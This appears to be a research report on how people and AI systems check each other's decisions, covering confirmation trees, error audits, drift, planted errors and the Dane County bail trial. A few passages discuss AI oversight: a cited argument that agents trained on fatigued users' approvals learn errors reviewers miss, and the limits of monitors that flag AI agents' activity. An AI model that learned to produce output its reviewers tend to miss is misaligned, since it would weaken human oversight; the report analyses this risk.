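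People could close the gap by getting better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers measure this ability with a statistic from signal detection theory, $d' = z(u) - z(1-k)$, where $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A $d'$ of zero means that people adopt wrong advice as readily as right advice. The average rates above imply a $d'$ of about 0.4. People in the invented office could match an independent tie-breaker by adopting 75% of correct advice and rejecting 75% of wrong advice, which would take a $d'$ of about 1.35, roughly three times as high.

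Explanations from the AI did not reliably help. In four of the datasets, some participants saw reasons for the AI's answer, such as highlighted words or marked areas of an image. The tree was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a human tie-breaker was little better than a coin toss. With those numbers, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, far below the 87% people would get by always following the AI.

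The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters a great deal. In the studies that measured the same people with and without advice, the weakest third did 17 points better in a tree with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about one point worse in a tree with a weak one. A hospital could have trainees make the first judgment and keep its senior doctors for disputes, which are a minority of cases.

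These results might not hold for tie-breakers in live use. The people in the reanalysis judged each case as an ordinary one, unaware that it would count as a dispute. A doctor who receives only disputed cases knows that they are difficult, and could respond by working more carefully or by habitually siding with colleagues.

### Recording a judgment first

In a simpler remedy that needs no second person, the decision-maker records an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this type of safeguard, called a cognitive forcing function, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses how people and AI models should check software, cites their finding that such safeguards reduce over-reliance on AI.

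But people can also rely on the AI too little. In at least three of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. Advised people did worse than the tree in those datasets, among others. Committing to an answer first can make someone slower to adopt good advice as well as bad.

It also does not guarantee that people will choose well between the two answers. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China categorised patients' throat disease, then saw an assessment that an AI had made from a voice recording. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Accuracy rose on cases the AI got right and fell on cases it got wrong, and the clinicians were not clearly more likely to adopt correct recommendations than incorrect ones. The study had no group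 that reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the remedy on an AI that was breaking down. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its accuracy to 90% for the first ten cases, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the next ten and 0% for the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

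Final accuracy, averaged over both groups, fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong in every case in that block, so these figures are also the shares of wrong recommendations that the physicians rejected.

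The researchers had predicted the opposite. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block is less certain. That gap was 12.5 points, and the published spread of scores implies a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone could explain it. It is safer to conclude that judging first did not protect these physicians. Showing that it harmed them would take a larger trial.

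In the group that judged first, the physicians' accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed roughly stable over the four blocks, so they lost accuracy when they revised their answers. Their confidence in those first answers still fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians responded to the growing disagreement by doubting themselves. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

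The trial has limits. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and none of them could examine a patient or consult other tests. The AI's drop from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases is also unusual. Since the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, nobody can separate their effect from that of the wrong recommendations.

Still, the result shows a weakness in the remedy, which keeps the first recorded answer independent of the AI but not the final answer, the only one that counts. An organisation that already records first answers could preserve that independence by sending each disagreement to a second person instead of back to the first person, which would turn the procedure into a hybrid confirmation tree.

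A tree would not have kept decisions accurate in the last block either. If the AI is always wrong, the final decision is right only when two people, each right 75% of the time, are both right, which happens in 56% of cases. But the share of disputed cases would rise from 30% with a 90% accurate AI to 75%, and anyone monitoring for drift could notice that increase before the right answers were known.

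### Separate limits on harm and on missed rescues

Another approach lets the AI influence people but limits the damage. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, set separate limits on two ways an AI can fail a person. It can steer the person away from a right answer, which they call counterfactual harm, or it can fail to supply the right answer when the person has missed it. They limit each failure separately because an overall accuracy target can hide a trade-off between the two.

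The person begins with a short list of possible answers, and the AI replies with its own list. They can exchange messages and revise their lists over several rounds. In the version the researchers tested, harm occurs if the AI's list omits a right answer on the person's current list. A missed rescue occurs if the right answer is on neither list in the final round.

The AI estimates a probability for every possible answer and includes those whose improbability, defined as one minus the probability, is below a threshold. Answers that the person has already listed face one threshold, $\tau$, and all other answers face another, $\lambda$. The AI can therefore be slow to drop a person's idea and still be selective about adding its own. Once the right answer to case $t$ is known, the method updates the first threshold:

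$$\tau_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \tau_t + \eta(E_t - \varepsilon)\}.$$

$E_t$ is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, $\varepsilon$ is the limit on harm, and $\eta$ sets how fast the threshold moves. With a limit of 5% and $\eta = 0.1$, each harmful omission raises the threshold by 0.095, and each case without one lowers it by 0.005. The increases and decreases cancel out when harm occurs once in 20 cases. The same rule adjusts $\lambda$ using the limit on missed rescues.

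Noorani and colleagues prove that over $T$ cases the rate of harm is at most $\varepsilon + (1+\eta)/(\eta T)$. In this example, the limit is 16% after 100 cases and about 6% after 1,000. This holds however people behave and whether or not the cases change over time, which is useful because both can change once an AI is in use.

The researchers tested the method with 50 people who did 20 trials each. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second, guessed how many triangles, squares or stars it contained by giving a range of three numbers, and then revised their guess with help from an AI that had analysed a noisy copy of the picture. In the version with limits of 5% on harm and 50% on missed rescues, people whose first range included the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's list included it and in 35.3% when the list omitted it. In another version, with a looser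 limit on harm, people who had missed the right number recovered it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's list included it and in 6.4% when the list omitted it. Pictures that were hard for both the person and the AI may explain some of these gaps. But the researchers also assigned people at random to versions with different limits, and people abandoned right answers more often under the looser limit on harm.

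The guarantee covers the AI's list, which people can ignore. People failed to recover the right number in almost two-thirds of the trials in which the AI offered it. An AI could also meet both limits with a uselessly long list. Both limits apply to failures as a share of all cases, so a 5% limit on harm allows a higher rate among the cases the person had right.

The biggest practical obstacle is that the method needs the right answer after every case. A shape-counting experiment can supply it immediately, but a screening programme may wait years for it, and a bail court may never get it.

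### How independence wears away

Even under a well-designed procedure, the two judgments can lose their independence over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a person's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure" and that organisations have to maintain it deliberately.

Loss of skill is one way this could happen. In the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), doctors' unaided detection fell after their centres introduced AI. Sánchez treats this drop as a signal that needs further testing.

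A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

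| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers had adjusted for other differences where needed. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp afterwards were plausibly anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The Polish fall corresponds to odds about 27% lower, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a loss that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, and three of the inexperienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. It is still unclear whether routine AI use erodes skill, and how quickly.

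If it does, both the first person and the tie-breaker in the hybrid confirmation tree would get worse. In the invented office, a fall in human accuracy from 75% to 69% would lower the tree's accuracy from 86.3% to 81.8%, even if all errors stayed independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular unaided practice, along with planted errors that give reviewers a reason to stay alert. Both take time, and a planted error must never reach a real patient or applicant.

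Because developers often train models on human feedback, the AI can also become more like the people who check it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a feedback loop in systems that carry out long tasks and repeatedly ask a user for approval. Users who face many requests stop reading them closely. If developers then train the next model on those approvals, it learns to produce whatever tired people accept, and its remaining errors will be ones that reviewers tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could happen but do not measure the effect.

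Training on overrides has a similar problem. In the invented office, with advice at the measured uptake, people would override the AI in 252 of 1,000 cases and be right in 120 of them and wrong in 132. A developer who treated every override as a correction would teach the model more errors than it removed. In those 132 cases the AI had been right and the person wrong, so training on them would make the new model's errors overlap more with people's. Another 80 of the AI's errors would go into the training data as right answers, 50 because the person had made the same mistake and 30 because the person had adopted the AI's.

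Training the model on a reference standard, such as biopsy results, avoids this. If no such standard exists, a developer can at least separate people's unaided first answers from the decisions they made after seeing the AI's advice, so that the model doesn't learn from decisions it influenced.

### What the EU AI Act asks

European law addresses the problem mainly through the people doing the checking. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools used in hiring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can spot anomalies, interpret the output, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

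These duties do not apply yet. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, says most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the original deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

For most systems, Article 14 leaves open how an organisation should prevent automation bias. It comes closest to requiring independent judgments in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. There, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, an employer could try to comply with Article 14 by training recruiters to be aware of automation bias, although training did not stop the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial from following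 wrong advice.

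## Measuring the joint error rate when the right answer can be established

To find out whether mutual checking reduces wrong decisions, an organisation has to compare its decisions with the right answers. For at least some cases, a biopsy can supply the right answer in breast screening, a follow-up visit in diagnosis, and a fresh interview in benefit payments. The measurement needs two stages because the errors a person and an AI make separately do not determine what they decide together.

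### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals carry out a paired-error audit before adopting a language model:

1. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan for each case before seeing any AI output.
2. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance.
4. They sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong.
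5. The hospital repeats the audit with clinicians using the model.

The people who establish the right answer should not see the model's answer. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies seeking US approval for medical tests, warns that a test will look better than it is if its own result helps determine the benchmark. The guidance also advises against discarding unclear results. If a model hedges on a yes-or-no question, evaluators can count the answer first as a yes and then as a no, and report both totals.

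The first four steps establish only the range of possible error rates for final decisions, and the fifth shows where in that range the hospital falls. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If clinicians then use the model, 1.5% of final decisions will be wrong if they always choose the right answer when the two disagree, and 15.5% if they always choose the wrong one.

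A fair comparison between the two stages also has to combine people's answers in the same way. Shi and colleagues scored the most common answer from a group. On one set of factual questions, they initially had about seven unaided ratings per question but only about three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of AI assistance until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

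The audit is still a proposal. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on its own cases.

### How many cases an audit needs

In the invented audit, shared errors occur in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the 0.71% that independence predicts, although phi is only about 0.10. But the audit found only 15 shared errors, and another 1,000 patients might easily have produced 10 or 20. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. If we treat the clinician's and the model's own error rates as exact, shared errors are between 1.3 and 3.5 times as common as independence predicts, and phi is between about 0.03 and 0.23.

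Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit on shared errors in advance, for example 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. Here the limit is about 0.86%, and the whole interval lies above it, so the model fails. If the interval had included the limit, the audit would have been too small to decide, and the hospital would have had to check more cases or restrict where it used the model.

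Passing is much harder than failing. A pair whose errors are independent would share about 7 errors in 1,000 cases, but the top of the interval falls below the limit only if the audit finds no more than 2. Amoei and colleagues calculate that this happens in only 3% of audits. With 20,000 cases, the pair would share about 142 errors and could pass with up to 145, so it would pass 60% of the time. Raising the pass rate to 90% would take roughly 40,000 cases.

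Most AI systems, including useful ones, would fail to meet this limit even in a very large audit. In every human–AI comparison tabulated earlier, from diagnosis to forged photographs, the human and the AI were both wrong on the same case at least 1.3 times as often as independence predicts, as expected when some cases are hard for everybody. The limit is a sensible guard against assuming independence, but a poor test of whether to adopt a model. The model in the invented audit, for example, fails it but could still help clinicians avoid 80 of their 95 errors.

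A limit on the joint error rate would be more practical, because final errors are more common than shared ones. If checking lowered wrong decisions from 9.5% to 4.3%, two samples of 1,000 cases each would be enough to show a clear improvement.

Researchers who compare the errors of people and image classifiers face the same shortage of errors. Estimates of overlap become much less certain when errors are rare. For this reason, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials per judge and tasks with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%, but a hospital cannot select patients by the difficulty of their cases to reach that accuracy range.

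Four published counts show how little a small sample can establish. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of specially trained language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. Both were right on 24, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13 and neither on 20. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 19, so there was almost no excess. Yet the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.5 times the expected number, so this AI-expert pair too would fail the limit of 1.2.

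### Two AIs with the same accuracy

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two AI systems for a yes-or-no decision. Each system is wrong in 75 of the same 1,000 cases, and the clinicians are wrong in 95 of them. AI A has the error pattern from the invented audit.

| AI A | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 845 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 15 |

AI B makes most of its errors on cases that clinicians also get wrong.

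| AI B | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 890 | 35 |
| AI wrong | 15 | 60 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise both systems as 92.5% accurate. But if a third reader settles disagreements and is right in 80% of them, the hospital makes 43 wrong decisions with AI A and 70 with AI B. AI A loses this advantage if a coin toss settles the disagreements, because the hospital then makes 85 wrong decisions with either system. If the third reader is wrong more often than right, AI B is safer because it causes fewer disagreements.

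AI B agrees with clinicians in 95% of cases and AI A in 86%, so a hospital that judged quality by agreement would buy the worse checker. The FDA guidance notes that two tests can agree and both be wrong.

When more than two answers are possible, the cases that both judges get wrong should be split by whether their answers match, because only identical wrong answers look like agreement and go unnoticed. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses misclassification agreement, which measures how often both judges give the same wrong answer in these cases, after correcting for matches expected by chance.

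Accuracy also doesn't show whether an AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers model a rule that takes each answer from either the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right given how confident each is. They measure the quality of the AI's confidence as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

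If a person is right 80% of the time and equally confident about every case, Li and Steyvers's formula predicts 82% accuracy when they are paired with an AI that is also 80% accurate but whose confidence scores only 0.6 on this measure. With an AI that is only 75% accurate but scores 0.85, the pair reaches 87%. The formula's predictions closely matched results from combining people's and neural networks' labels for distorted photographs. But it assumes an ideal rule for combining the two judgments, and the rules that Shi and colleagues tested on harder tasks did not reliably beat the better judge.

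### Following right advice and following wrong advice

The second stage of the audit should record the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. A hospital can then work out how often clinicians follow the AI and whether they follow it in the right cases.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that does this with two rates, the share of correct advice that people adopt when it contradicts their own answer and the share of wrong advice that they reject. The formula for AI advice given earlier uses the same two rates.

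Berger and colleagues put these rates at 34% and 80% in the reanalysis of ten datasets described earlier. A single reliance figure would not have shown that people were poor at adopting good advice but fairly good at resisting bad advice.

The table shows two invented hospitals that both use AI A. Clinicians never abandon an answer that the AI shares.

| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted (80 cases) | 60 (75%) | 25 (31%) |
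| Wrong advice rejected (60 cases) | 50 (83%) | 15 (25%) |
| Disagreements in which the clinician switched | 50% | 50% |
| Final decisions that match the AI's | 93% | 93% |
| Override rate | 7% | 7% |
| Wrong decisions in 1,000 | 45 | 115 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the third and fourth rows the switch fraction and the agreement fraction. Both are common measures of reliance, but each has the same value in both hospitals, even though the AI halves the clinicians' errors in one and adds 20 errors in the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, also warns that agreement with the AI does not show whether the person was right to agree.

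The override rate is no better, because a rate close to the AI's error rate does not show that people are overriding the right cases. At both hospitals, the AI is wrong in 7.5% of cases and people override it in 7%, but 50 of the 70 overrides at Hospital X are right, compared with 15 of the 70 at Hospital Y. A very low override rate is more informative. If an AI is wrong in 7.5% of yes-or-no cases and people override it in 2%, they must be accepting its errors in at least 5.5% of cases.

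People can also correct fewer of an AI's errors while their average accuracy barely changes. In one of Shi and colleagues' conditions, people chose from three candidate answers by Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy was 61.7% with this help and 62.5% without it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The share of questions that both the person and Sonnet alone got wrong therefore rose from 22.0% to about 27.6%.

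A different form of help, in which Gemini split each task into parts and filled in those it was confident about, raised people's average accuracy by two points but cut their accuracy on tasks Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned participants at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these changes. The averages alone would not have shown these drops.

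### Checking the cases on which both agree

Once the AI is in use, establishing the right answer for every case is usually too expensive. The FDA guidance advises against estimating accuracy by checking only the disputed cases, a method it calls discrepant resolution. The method can seem efficient because at least one judge must be wrong in each disputed case, but it in effect assumes that the judges are right whenever they agree.

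With AI A, a hospital that checked only the disputed cases would find 60 of the AI's 75 errors. With AI B, it would find only 15 of 75 and conclude that the AI was wrong 1.5% of the time. The method therefore underestimates an AI's error rate most when its errors overlap most with people's. According to the FDA, checking disputes against a reference standard can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much.

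The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreed cases as well and weight each one properly. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) works out the statistics. In its invented example, a laboratory sorts 3,000 specimens into four groups by their results on a new test and an existing one, then applies a perfect test to 200 specimens from each group. The new test's sensitivity appears to be 90% when judged against the existing test, but its true sensitivity is about 95.6%. The 800 perfect tests give as precise an estimate as about 1,450 would have given without the sorting.

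The saving is smaller when the aim is to count rare shared errors. Suppose the hospital using AI A checks all 140 disputed cases and 200 of the 860 agreed ones, so each agreed case in the sample represents 4.3. If 3 of the 200 are wrong, the best estimate is 13 shared errors, but the interval runs from about 4 to 37. A sample of 50 agreed cases would contain no shared errors about 40% of the time, and a hospital could easily mistake that result for proof that there were none.

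Reviewing cases the AI didn't flag also lets people correct errors it missed. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, if the AI flags 60% of visible errors instead of 80%, the number of jurisdictions whose error rates fall below 6% drops by two under AI review alone. When people also review unflagged cases, that number drops by only one, from 26 to 25.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged records. Reviewing flagged records can reveal false alarms, but it cannot measure how much harmful activity the monitors miss. To measure that, people would also need to examine a random sample of the unflagged records.

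### Planting known errors

Another way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors whose right answers are known. Many countries require this in airport baggage screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that threat image projection inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags. This gives screeners practice at finding threats they would otherwise rarely see, and it identifies screeners who miss too many. However, some of the inserted images look unnatural, and spotting a fake for that reason doesn't show that a screener would spot a real weapon.

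The measured joint error rate also depends on the kind of error tested. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this shared weakness.

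Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results give a catch rate without a false-correction rate. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. Separately, people examined 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 unaltered papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. This is the share of alarms that were justified, not how often an alarm would lead someone to spoil correct work. To measure that, an organisation would need to include cases known to be right and record how many its reviewers change.

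Planting many errors gives quicker results but may change how carefully people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts, some containing one wrong figure. The model checked more when it was told that errors were more common. It caught 32% of the errors when it made one lookup, 48% when it made three, and all of them when it made nine. If people respond in the same way, an employer that plants errors in 10% of cases when the natural rate is 1% will measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers achieve on ordinary days.

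A low planting rate avoids this but produces little data. If one in every 200 cases contains a planted error, a reader who sees 5,000 cases a year will see 25 planted errors. If the reader catches 15, the measured rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%. An interval that wide may be adequate for evaluating a department, but not for ranking its staff.

### Serious errors, drift and updates

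A shared error about a mild rash and one about a heart attack count equally in the four groups. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals, before seeing any results, to set a separate, stricter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm. If such cases make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 will contain about ten. They describe this as the minimum for detecting a problem, not enough for a precise estimate. Even if the clinician and model are never both wrong on those ten, the interval for their shared-error rate extends to 28%. A hospital can learn more by adding serious cases from its archive, as long as it reports them separately and keeps them from distorting the overall rates.

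Audit results also go out of date. Amoei and colleagues use the term "complementarity drift" for when two judges become less able to correct each other, and recommend recalculating the four counts regularly from checked samples of live cases. This is possible only if clinicians keep recording their own answer before seeing the model's. The warning signs are a rising shared-error rate and a fall in the number of clinician errors the model catches.

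Small samples make drift hard to detect. If one sample of 1,000 cases contains 15 shared errors and the next contains 25, the increase could be due to chance. A hospital would have to combine several periods, or accept some false alarms in return for an earlier warning.

An update to the model can change how many errors it shares with clinicians. Suppose a new version of AI A is wrong in 60 cases instead of 75, but shares 40 of those errors with clinicians instead of 15. The vendor can report a fifth fewer errors, but with a third reader who is right in 80% of disputes, the hospital's wrong decisions rise from 43 to 55. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes, and cites research by Goel and colleagues which found that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. That research compared models only with each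 other, so it does not establish that their errors also become more like people's.

Repeating the first stage after an update can take fairly little work. The hospital already has the clinicians' unaided answers and the reference standard for its old cases, so it only has to run the new version on those cases, as long as the vendor hasn't trained on them. The second stage needs clinicians again, because they may respond differently to the new version's advice. Amoei and colleagues expect repeated audits to be hardest where vendors update often. They advise hospitals to secure, before buying a model, access to its logs and the right to test it silently, and to name people with the authority to pause it.

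## Measuring errors when the decision hides the outcome

A bail court cannot carry out the paired-error audit because its data has selective labels, meaning that the right answer is unknown for every defendant it detains. Even when the judge and the tool both favor detention, nobody can tell whether they are both right or both wrong. The audit's four counts therefore omit every case in which the judge ordered detention, and collecting more cases doesn't fix this. The gap is even larger for employers, who usually reject most applicants.

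Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a court can still find out whether a tool makes its judges more accurate. Their method measures how much the tool changes the judges' error rate, but not the error rate itself.

### Cancelling the hidden part

Suppose a judge chooses between release and cash bail, and whether the judge sees the tool's recommendation is random. A miss is a release followed by a new offence. A needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence if released. The court can count misses and releases with no new offence, but not needless bails.

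Let $M$, $R$ and $N$ be the shares of cases that end in a miss, a right release and a needless bail, with the subscript 1 for judges who see the recommendation and 0 for judges who don't. Let $S$ be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. Because chance alone forms the two groups, $S$ is the same in both, apart from random variation. Every such defendant gets either a right release or a needless bail, so

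$$R_1 + N_1 = S = R_0 + N_0$$

$$N_1 - N_0 = R_0 - R_1$$

$$(M_1 + N_1) - (M_0 + N_0) = (M_1 - M_0) - (R_1 - R_0).$$

The left side of the last line is the change in the error rate, and the court can observe everything on the right. In an invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each group, the records might show this:

| | Judge doesn't see the tool | Judge sees the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new offence | 200 | 180 |
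| Released, no new offence | 550 | 560 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Misses fall by 20. Right releases rise by 10, so needless bails must fall by 10, even though the judges set bail more often. The tool therefore prevents 30 errors per 1,000 cases. The total number of errors depends on $S$, which nobody knows:

| Defendants in 1,000 who would stay out of trouble | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Change |
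|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 + 50 = 250 | 180 + 40 = 220 | −30 |
| 700 | 200 + 150 = 350 | 180 + 140 = 320 | −30 |

These records fit any value from 560 to 800, so the unaided judges could be wrong in anywhere from 21% to 45% of cases, but the change is the same for every value in that range. If a needless bail is $\ell$ times as bad as a miss, the right side becomes $(M_1 - M_0) - \ell(R_1 - R_0)$, which the court can also observe.

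### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment that ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judges (court officers called commissioners) chose mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which frees the defendant on a signed promise to return. A county formula turned the assessment's scores into a recommendation for one or the other.

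Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's criminal history only if the number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

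The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. In the preprint of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the full counts of agreement and disagreement:

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Judge didn't see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
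| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation disagreed with it in 24.5% of cases, compared with 30.1% for those who didn't. Both groups set cash bail in about a quarter of cases, so the tool mainly affected which defendants had cash bail set rather than how many.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this shift brought no significant change in total errors, misses, or needless bails, either across all defendants or separately by race or sex. They also found no significant evidence that judges who saw the recommendation overrode it in the right cases.

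An earlier release of the data, for which Imai and colleagues published counts of new offences, shows how the subtraction works on real cases:

| Share of cases | Judge didn't see the tool | Judge saw the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |

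Misses fell by 1.1 points and needless bails by 0.7, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points after rounding. But the margin of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points either way, so the tool could have prevented errors in 9% of cases or added them in more than 5%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered. That is fair for a large effect, but reliably detecting a 2-point fall would take roughly 25,000 cases in each group, unless adjusting for defendants' characteristics reduced the noise.

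The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found little effect, although the tool changed some decisions noticeably. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% got a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it wasn't. Among all defendants, 28% committed a new offence when the tool was available and 27% when it wasn't. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the tool was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores.

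### Why the tool alone gets a range

The trial never let the tool decide a case, so it has no data on how defendants would have behaved under the tool's decisions. The tool's errors can differ from the judge's only where the two disagree, which happened in 284 cases among judges who didn't see the tool. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond and the tool recommended bail, and the defendant's conduct shows which was right. In the other 89, the judge set bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, so we don't know whether the defendant would have offended on a signature bond. The judge was right in all 89 if every defendant would have offended, and wrong in all 89 if none would have. These cases could therefore shift the difference in errors by 89 in either direction, a range of 178 out of 943 cases, or about 19 percentage points.

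The other group of judges set bail against the tool's advice in only 7.4% of cases, so their decisions reveal more about the defendants the tool would release. Because the two groups of defendants are alike, that information applies to both, and it narrows the range to about 15 points at most. The range gets narrower as judges release more of the defendants the tool would release.

Even a wide range of possible error rates supports some conclusions. The tool would impose no more needless bails than the unaided judges only if at least 106 (54%) of the 195 defendants it recommended holding would have committed a new offence. Among all defendants with signature bonds in that group, only 30% did. Total errors are harder to compare. If a third of the 195 offended, the tool's error rate could be anywhere from 2.5 percentage points below the judges' to 16 points above it.

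The published results, which also use defendants' characteristics to tighten the ranges, follow this pattern. The tool alone would have produced substantially more needless bails than the judges, while the difference in misses was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judges'. Overall, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the judges were better only if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio, the data don't establish which is better, though they didn't favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The evidence that the tool alone is harsher is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes more errors.

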